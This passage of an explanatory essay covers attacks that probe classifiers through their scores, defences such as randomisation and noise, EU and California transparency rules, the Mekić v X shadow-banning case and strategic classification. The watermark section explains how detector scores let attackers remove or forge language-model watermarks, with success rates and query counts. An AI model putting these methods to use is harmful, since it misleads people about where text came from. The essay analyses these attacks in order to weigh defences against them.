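| Email under attack | 66.1% | 86.8% |

The randomised defence made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary email, but far fewer under attack. For the attack, the researchers calculated the most damaging change to the 20 features, with a penalty for large changes, instead of finding it by probing. They didn't write any spam that would produce those features, and they describe the test as preliminary.

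In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness both when training a filter and when using it. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, already involve some randomness, but the added randomness made them more robust on spam and network intrusion data.

### When an even chance is best

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) found that the best choice for an operator with two filters of unequal quality is usually either to pick between them with equal probability or not to randomise at all, rather than to use the better one most of the time and the worse one occasionally.

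In their model, the attacker sees an unlimited number of messages with the service's verdicts and finds the single classifier that fits them best. If the two filters disagree on a share Δ of messages and the service uses one of them with probability *p*, the attacker's copy has an error rate of

Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The error rate of the attacker's copy is highest when *p* is one half, where it is 5% if the filters disagree on 10% of messages. Without randomisation, the attacker can make the copy as accurate as they like, because they can learn from examples any filter that the operator can.

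The best defence depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one message that is certain to get past one of the filters. In the model, that message gets past the other filter with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker will aim at whichever filter the service uses more often, so the service should use both equally, even if one is much less accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

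If the filters disagree on 10% of messages, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. Good filters give even less protection because they rarely disagree. Two filters that each make mistakes on 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li point out that the formula seems to favour bad filters, but they don't recommend using them.

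This makes randomisation look less useful than it did in Colbaugh and colleagues' test. One reason may be that the model is based on how often filters disagree about ordinary messages. Two filters that check different words might disagree much more often about spam stuffed with words that fool one of them.

Vorobeychik and Li found that a service facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect many messages without being tailored to one, should usually just use its more accurate filter. Randomising can still help if that filter is much easier to attack. They consider most spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person, closer to a targeted one. By this analysis, an ordinary spam filter has little reason to randomise.

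Another experiment tested how well an attacker could copy filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Splitting the features between two filters and choosing between them at random with equal probability made the copies less accurate. This advantage faded as the filters were trained on more emails, because the two filters became more alike.

A service can randomise the threshold instead of the classifier. Lisý et al. (2014) found in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that using several thresholds forces a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks. Their examples came from network intrusion detection.

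### Noise against attackers who expect it

Most tests of noise against actual query attacks use images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh noise to each image before classifying it. The attacks they study make a small change to an image and compare the scores before and after. Noise hides the effect of that change only if the noise is large enough relative to the change. When the noise and the change were the same size, one attack succeeded almost every time.

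An attacker can respond by making larger changes, but these are less precise. When the researchers made the changes five times as large, the failure rates of two attacks rose from about 5% to 23% and 26%. They also concluded that averaging repeated answers helps the attacker only to a limited extent. However, adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate for everyone.

Text may be harder to protect with random answers, because changing one word can change a score a lot. In 2017, misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" lowered a Perspective score by 64 points. Noise large enough to hide a drop of that size would make the score useless to honest writers too.

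Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compared several defences in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowing attackers up to 1,000 queries per image. On small photographs, one of the strongest attacks succeeded 99% of the time without a defence. Adding noise to the image reduced this to 81%, adding noise to the classifier's output to 64%, and randomly stretching or shrinking the differences between the scores to 47%. The researchers' own method, which isn't random, reduced it to 31% by calculating scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction while leaving the top label unchanged.

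They then tested three of the defences on larger photographs against attackers who adapted. One attack averaged ten answers at a time, and another used a technique called Pendulum.

| Defence | Attack that averages answers | Pendulum attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling of scores | 36% | 24% |
| AAA, an earlier method that misleads attackers | 22% | 41% |
| Javeri and colleagues' method | 24% | 30% |

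Averaging was the better attack only against random scaling, as one would expect, since the other two defences don't rely on chance. Even there, it failed in nearly two-thirds of cases, so noise can be useful when queries are limited. These figures don't show what an attacker with 100,000 queries could do.

Some defences that use randomness may not need much of it. Lucas and colleagues examined a defence that adds random noise to an image and then uses another model to clean it up. Against an attacker with full access to the system, it classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns worked as well as fresh noise, so most of the protection came from the cleaning.

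### A watermark detector with a noisy score

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text written by a language model. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of one) divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. The detector's score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that average. With a threshold of 4, the text needs at least 129 green tokens to count as watermarked.

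A public detector would let anyone check where a text came from, but its scores would also help people tamper with the watermark. They might remove it to hide their use of AI, or forge it to make a company's model appear to have written something offensive. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, did both by trying several candidates for each token and using the detector's score to choose between them. Removal always worked and took about 2.4 queries per token. Forgery worked 98% of the time and took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text.

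Their defence adds noise to the score, using an idea from differential privacy. They scale the noise to the largest effect that replacing one token could have on the score. In the example above, a replacement can turn at most two tokens green, the new token and the one after it, which raises the score by about 0.28. They calculate the noise from the text and a secret key, so an attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a query.

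At the chosen noise level, the detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%, while the success rate of forgery fell from 98% to zero. This is a much better tradeoff than giving a fifth of users the wrong answer, partly because the noise only needs to hide the effect of one token, and watermarked text normally scores well above the threshold.

However, the forgers in this test used the same method as before. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could replace several tokens at once for a larger effect, although this would take many more queries. An attacker could also test the same pair of tokens in many different texts, each with its own noise, and average the results. The defence is also less effective against removal, because even choosing tokens almost at random weakens a watermark.

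Later work suggests that a detector could prevent most forgery by not showing a score. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) compared attackers who had no detector, attackers who saw only its verdict, and attackers who saw a score for every token. The table shows how often each group succeeded by rephrasing texts, against a green-list watermark.

| What the attacker sees | Watermark removed | Watermark forged |
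|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.4% |
| The verdict | 96% | 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 100% | 79% |

A single score for the whole text reveals nearly as much as a score for every token, because an attacker can change one token and see how the total changes. Attackers can use the verdict mostly to decide when to stop rephrasing, so it helps with removal but hardly at all with forgery. A forger who first found a text close to the threshold, as Lowd and Meek's prober does, might learn more from the verdicts than these attackers did.

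Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. Forgers who use the public detector raise the public score but not the private one, and the company can detect the imbalance. When forgers could see every token's public score and limited the imbalance, they fooled the public detector almost every time, but at most 45% of their forgeries also got past the company's private checks. Unlike adding noise, this keeps the public detector's answers consistent, but each key carries only part of the watermark.

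### Identical texts, different decisions

If two branches of a gym email the same notice about a free class and a randomised filter blocks only one, the receptionist who sent the blocked email has a reasonable complaint. Nothing in her notice explains the difference, and rewriting it may not help. Random decisions also favour people who keep trying, because a spammer's software can resend a message all day, while the receptionist may give up after one rejection.

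Fixing the noise for each text gives both branches the same decision. But if one notice says "Hi" and the other says "Hello", the filter may still treat them differently for no good reason. A notice blocked because of the noise also stays blocked however many times the receptionist sends it, whereas fresh noise would give her another chance.

A service can avoid this problem by adding noise only to the score it displays and basing its decision on the real one. Javeri and colleagues showed that this is possible with a method that changes the scores but never the classifier's top label. The displayed score must stay on the same side of the threshold as the real one. Otherwise the receptionist might see a score of 45% on a message that the filter blocked for exceeding 50%.

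This makes the decisions consistent, but the scores can still mislead people. Javeri and colleagues' method shifted an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes on a standard set of photographs. If a comment warning tool altered its scores in a similar way, a writer who removed an insult might see the toxicity score go up and put the insult back. Rounding the score would sometimes reveal more to a prober, but it wouldn't give the writer false information.

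Adding noise to the score does nothing against a prober who uses only the verdicts. At best, it makes probing as slow as it would be with label-only feedback, which Tramèr and colleagues found took 20 to 100 times as many queries as feedback with scores. A service can get the same protection by hiding the score, so adding noise makes sense mainly when users need some indication of how close they are to the threshold.

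Randomness may be easier to justify when it decides which messages a person checks. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates what a system learns about attackers from what the operator does with that knowledge, and allows the operator's decisions to be random. A mail service could, for example, send a random sample of borderline messages to a reviewer. The receptionist's notice might arrive late if selected, but the reviewer would judge it by its content.

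## Laws that require reasons and public detectors, and the argument for secrecy

An operator worried about probing can restrict content without telling its author. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids hosting services, which store content for their users, from doing this in most cases. The Act has applied to X and other very large platforms since August 2023, and to smaller services since February 2024.

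### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 of the Act, a hosting service that restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user clear and specific reasons. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. The service must give its reasons by the date the restriction starts, "regardless of why or how it was imposed", according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The duty applies only if the service has contact details for the user.

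Suppose a social network hides the gym receptionist's notice about a free class. The table shows what the network must tell her, with an invented example of each item.

| What Article 17 requires | Example |
|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and for how long | "We have hidden your notice from search results in the EU for seven days." |
| The facts behind the decision | "Your notice of 3 March invites people to a free class. Nobody reported it to us." |
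| Any use of automation | "An automated filter found the notice and hid it." |
| The law or term at issue, and how the content breaks it | "Rule 4 bans advertising, and your notice promotes a business." |
| Ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, use a dispute body or go to court." |

The list doesn't include a score, a threshold or the weight of any word. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let the user appeal effectively, but it isn't clear whether the network would have to tell the receptionist that "bonus" triggered the filter. Even without that detail, she can argue that her notice isn't an advertisement.

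Services don't have to give reasons when they restrict "deceptive high-volume commercial content" or when a court or other authority ordered the restriction. The first exception matters because platforms take far more action against spam than against anything else. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, added up X's own figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X acted 1,506 times because of the law and 4,532,028 times because of its own terms, and 97% of the actions based on its terms were automated measures against spam and platform manipulation. If the exception covered all of these automated measures, X would owe reasons for about 118,000 actions, or roughly 650 a day. It probably doesn't, since a network of fake accounts that spreads political messages isn't commercial.

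The exception is hard to apply fairly because the service relies on its own classifier to decide what is spam. If the classifier wrongly labels the receptionist's notice a mass advertising scam, she is legally entitled to reasons, because the notice isn't deceptive. But the service sends her nothing because it has treated the notice as spam, so she doesn't know there is a mistake to correct. If 1% of X's automated measures against spam were mistakes, that would be about 44,000 mistakes in six months in one country.

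### The account that X hid from search

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher with more than 20,000 followers on X, shared a news article there about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. His post contained the word "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography. X's automated system, which looks for certain words, restricted his whole account. His account stopped appearing in search results and search suggestions, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing his posts in their timelines.

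X didn't tell him. Two days later he heard from other users that they couldn't find him. He wrote to X and got an automatic reply recommending the Help Center. X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review, again without telling him. He first got a specific explanation on 12 January 2024, in a letter from X's lawyers, after he had gone to court.

Mekić represented himself in two cases. In the one based on the Digital Services Act, X told the Amsterdam District Court (2024) that Article 17 didn't apply, because it covers restrictions on specific content and X had restricted an account. The judge answered that hiding an account also makes each post in it less visible. X also argued that it had sent Mekić three messages, but the judge found that none of them met the requirements. Finally, X argued that sending full reasons would be disproportionate given the number of posts on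 the platform. The judge rejected this because the Act places additional duties on large platforms.

Mekić gained very little from winning. The judge found a breach of Article 17 but refused to declare it formally or to order a statement of reasons, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him. X had to refund $1.87 of his subscription, pay €162.43 in costs, and give him a proper point of contact. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, says the court declared that X had violated the Act, but the court's only formal declaration concerned a breach of contract.

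Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, notes that Article 17 has no general exception for cases where giving reasons would be disproportionate. He accepts that explanations could in theory help spammers, but considers this a remote concern while platforms so often give no reasons. He also points out that a search ban is fairly easy to demonstrate, because anyone can search for the user's name. If a platform shows a post to fewer people, its author may never be able to prove it.

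### Trade secrets and an internal log

Mekić's other case relied on the GDPR, the EU data protection law that gives people access to the data a company holds about them and to useful information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. X said a full answer would reveal trade secrets, which it feared Mekić would publish. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X had barely explained what those secrets were. The judge said Mekić had a right to know which factors had led to the decision, so that he could contest it, but no right to the detection algorithm, which he hadn't asked for.

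The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2025. As Irion and colleagues explain, people can demand an understandable account of how a particular decision was made, but not the mathematical formula behind it.

X also argued that the decision wasn't automated, because people had chosen the system's settings. The judge rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. The order required X to disclose any reputation scores and labels on the account, along with the entries about Mekić in Guano, an internal log of the actions X takes on each account. The penalty for delay was €4,000 a day, far more than the $1.87 refund.

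X released the log with large parts blacked out, and appealed. At a hearing in September 2025, it argued that people with bad intentions could compare such logs with their own posts to work out which words the system detects. This worry is realistic because Pearce and Landers copied a filter in much the same way, from the scores in Proofpoint's headers. A spammer could post 3,000 versions of an advertisement, request the log, and receive the labels for all of them at once.

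In an unpaid expert opinion on the appeal, Irion and colleagues doubted that this would make much difference. They argued that the log contains only the results of moderation, not its logic; that X can refuse some requests and check the identity of people who make suspicious ones; and that detection methods soon change. They added that users can already see when X removes a post or hides an account from search.

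The point about results is weak, because results are what a prober needs to build a copy. The delay is probably better protection. A company has a month to answer a GDPR request, so 50 queries sent one at a time could take four years, and even the answers to a single batch might be out of date when they arrived.

The appeal court read the unredacted log and weighed each part separately. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X lost on most of them. The company couldn't explain why showing this user the labels on his content would help anyone evade its systems. Only a few labels came from the spam filter, and some of those were out of date.

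The court did, however, allow X to withhold the names of employees and to give only the date of automated actions, not the exact time. If a log showed that X restricted a bot 40 seconds after its first post, the bot's owner would know roughly how long the next bot would have. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so leaving out the time removes up to log₂ 86,400, or about 16.4, bits of information from each entry. An honest user loses very little, because the date is usually enough to identify the post that caused the problem.

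The ruling came in April 2026, two and a half years after Mekić's request. Until then he had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government how anyone would check that X complied this time.

### Free detectors for the public

California and the EU have also adopted rules that give the public ways to check whether content came from AI. California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Each company must offer a free public tool that checks whether its own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The tool must report any provenance data it finds, meaning embedded information about where the content came from. The Act doesn't require a detector for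 text. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

The tool must also accept queries from other software, which makes automated probing easier. But a company may set reasonable limits on access to prevent or respond to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its AI system. That seems to allow a cap on queries if the company can show a real risk, not just a general fear of misuse.

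The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can detect it. The Act set the start date as 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for them to offer a free detector that gives a confidence score with each result.

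Displaying a detector's confidence could make a watermark easier to forge, as the experiments with watermark scores showed, and most people who want to know where a picture came from need only a yes or no. Provenance data can be safer to check in public if it carries a cryptographic signature. An almost correct signature fails just as a random one does, so a forger can't use the results to improve it one small change at a time, as they can with a watermark score.

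### Why moderators hide their word lists

A platform can publish its rules without revealing how it detects violations. New York requires social media companies to disclose details of their moderation policies. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that a federal judge rejected X's challenge to that law in August 2026. Reddit's volunteer moderators similarly publish their communities' rules, but many keep AutoModerator's patterns secret. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators from five large communities and found that moderators feared people who knew the patterns would get around them.

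Volunteer moderators have good reason to worry about publishing their word lists. A list of forty banned words only approximates a rule against insults, and publishing it shows people exactly what to misspell, saving them the hundreds of test posts they might otherwise need to discover the words. People can invent a new spelling in a few seconds, but a volunteer then has to notice it, add it to the list and check that the new pattern doesn't block innocent posts.

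If most of a platform's actions are against spam, most of its explanations will go to spammers unless it excludes them. A spammer who compares notices across a thousand accounts can learn more than an honest user who reads one notice and perhaps fixes one post.

Secrecy harms people like Mekić. X lifted his restriction three days after he first complained. Whether or not the complaint prompted the review, he could complain only because other people had noticed that he was missing. A user with 50 followers might never have found out. Even someone who suspects a restriction can't argue that a post was harmless without knowing which post it was.

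Secrecy also favors people who have time to experiment. Regular users learn from years of removed posts which words cause trouble, and some know a moderator they can ask. Spammers can test wording with spare accounts. A newcomer who posts once a month has none of these options.

Moderators can deal with much of this without publishing the word list. If they identify the post, name the rule and offer an appeal, an innocent user can get a mistake corrected. Newcomers would still be at a disadvantage, because a regular may know that "bonus" triggers the filter, while a newcomer knows only that the community doesn't allow advertising.

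### The basic game of strategic classification

The theory of strategic classification offers a way to test whether secrecy makes a classifier more accurate. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The operator first publishes a classifier. Each person then changes their input if getting accepted is worth more to them than the change costs. Let *f*(*z*) be 1 if the classifier accepts the input *z* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*(*x*, *z*) be the cost of changing *x* into *z*. Someone who starts with *x* submits the *z* that maximises

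*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*)

The operator wants the classifier to give an edited input the verdict that is correct for the original. Chen, Liu and Podimata's *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* gives the example of spammers who edit a message to get it into the inbox. The message remains spam however they edit it, and they have no wish to damage the filter for its own sake.

An operator can allow for these edits in advance by lowering the threshold. Suppose the operator of the four-word filter wants to block messages whose original score is above 2, but anyone can easily lower a message's score by 2 points. With a threshold of 2, a spammer can edit a message from 4 down to 2 and get it through. With a threshold of 0, the filter blocks even spam that starts at 2.5, because the edit lowers its score only to 0.5. But an honest message that starts at 1 now needs an edit too, and its sender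 will make that edit only if she knows about the new threshold. This defence therefore works badly when the operator keeps the rule secret.

### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) extends the game to people who can't see the classifier and try to learn it instead. The researchers define the price of opacity as

error when the rule is hidden − error when the rule is public

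If the price is positive, hiding the rule makes the classifier less accurate.

Suppose the four-word filter, with its usual threshold of 2, receives 100 messages. Eighty are ordinary messages that pass unchanged. Ten are honest club notices that contain "bonus" and score 3, so each needs one good word to pass. The other ten are spam messages that contain "free bonus" and score 5, so each needs two. The clubs are willing to add one word. If the rule is public, they all add "meeting" and get through. If it is hidden, six of them guess wrong and add a word the filter ignores, such as "class".

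| What the spammers do | Errors with a public rule | Errors with a hidden rule | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one word at most | 0 | 6 | +6 points |
| Add two words, but can't learn a hidden rule | 10 | 6 | −4 points |
| Add two words, and learn a hidden rule by probing | 10 | 16 | +6 points |

Hiding the rule helps only when it keeps determined spammers from learning it. If they can probe the classifier, they find "meeting" and "minutes" anyway. The clubs still don't know the rule, because a club that sends one notice a month has little reason to open a test account and try out words.

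Ghalme and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the price to be positive, and simple counting shows how such a condition can arise. Let *E* be the share of messages whose verdict changes when the operator hides the rule. Each change either creates an error or removes one that the public rule made. The number it removes can't exceed the number the public rule made, so

price of opacity ≥ *E* − 2 × error with a public rule

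Hiding the rule must therefore reduce accuracy if it changes more than twice as many verdicts as the public rule gets wrong. When the spammers add only one word, hiding the rule changes six verdicts and the public rule makes no errors, so accuracy falls by at least 6 points. The test misses some cases where hiding the rule reduces accuracy. When the spammers probe, it shows only that accuracy rises by no more than 14 points, although accuracy actually falls by 6.

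Chen and colleagues show how large the effect can be in either direction with an example of two email filters, here called A and B. Senders can make small edits to get past the filter they expect to face, and legitimate senders do this too. The table gives the share of emails each filter gets wrong.

| Which filter senders expect | Error if the operator uses A | Error if the operator uses B |
|---|---|---|
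| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 25% |

If senders expect A and the operator secretly uses B, the error is 5%, compared with 25% if they knew about B. If they expect B and the operator secretly uses A, the error is 90%, compared with 20% if they knew about A. Three-quarters of the emails in the example are legitimate messages that A narrowly rejects, and their senders don't know that a tiny edit would get them through.

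Chen and colleagues instead use these numbers to argue that testing a new filter on old email can mislead an operator. While the operator uses A, it gets 20% of emails wrong. B would get only 5% of those same emails wrong, so switching looks like a clear improvement. But once senders learn about the switch and adapt to B, the error rises to 25%. A secret change of filter can therefore work well at first and later leave the operator worse off.

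### Moderation that pulls posts back towards honesty

Spammers mainly want their message to arrive, but people on social media often want attention as well. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model users who exaggerate what they think in order to follow a harmful trend. A user who would honestly say *x* posts *z* instead. If the filter accepts the post, the user's payoff is

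*z* · *e* − *c*‖*z* − *x*‖²

Here *e* is the direction and strength of the trend, and *c* measures how much the user dislikes misrepresenting their own view. If the filter blocks the post, the user gets no benefit from the trend and is still worse off for any exaggeration. Without a filter, the user's best post is *x* + *e*/(2*c*).

Suppose a single scale measures how inflammatory a post is, with *e* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. Without moderation, everyone posts 1 point above their real view. If the platform publishes a threshold of 0.6, a user whose real view is at 0 posts at 0.6 instead of 1. The platform hasn't removed anything, and the post is closer to the user's real view. Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion by the square of the distance between the post and that view, so it falls from 1 to 0.36.

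They conclude that a platform should choose a threshold that a lot of content lies close to, while limiting the share of users whose preferred post it would block, rather than simply trying to suppress a trend. Finding the best filter of this kind is NP-hard, even for filters that only add up weights, so they propose an approximate method.

Public rules do better in the model because users can stop at 0.6 only if they know the threshold. The model assumes that users respond perfectly to the threshold, but most people who saw Twitter's warning posted their reply unchanged. The platform also has to know in advance which trend is harmful, and it needs examples of what people would have said without that trend. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest creating these examples by removing the rule-breaking parts of posts, but that already requires a reliable way to find those parts.

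Setting the threshold in a range where many posts score has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Real classifiers make mistakes, and a small error in the score is more likely to change the verdict on a post near the threshold, so more honest users would get the wrong verdict. Probers would also find it easier to collect borderline posts to start from.

A more basic problem is that Ahmadi and colleagues treat the filter's score as a true measure of harm. When a user edits a post that the filter would have blocked until it passes, they count the edit as beneficial, even if the user has only misspelled an insult. Chen and colleagues make the opposite assumption for email, that no edit ever turns spam into a legitimate message.

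Comments fall somewhere between the two models, since users responded to Twitter's warning both by making real improvements and by disguising what they wrote. Publishing a rule would probably encourage both responses.
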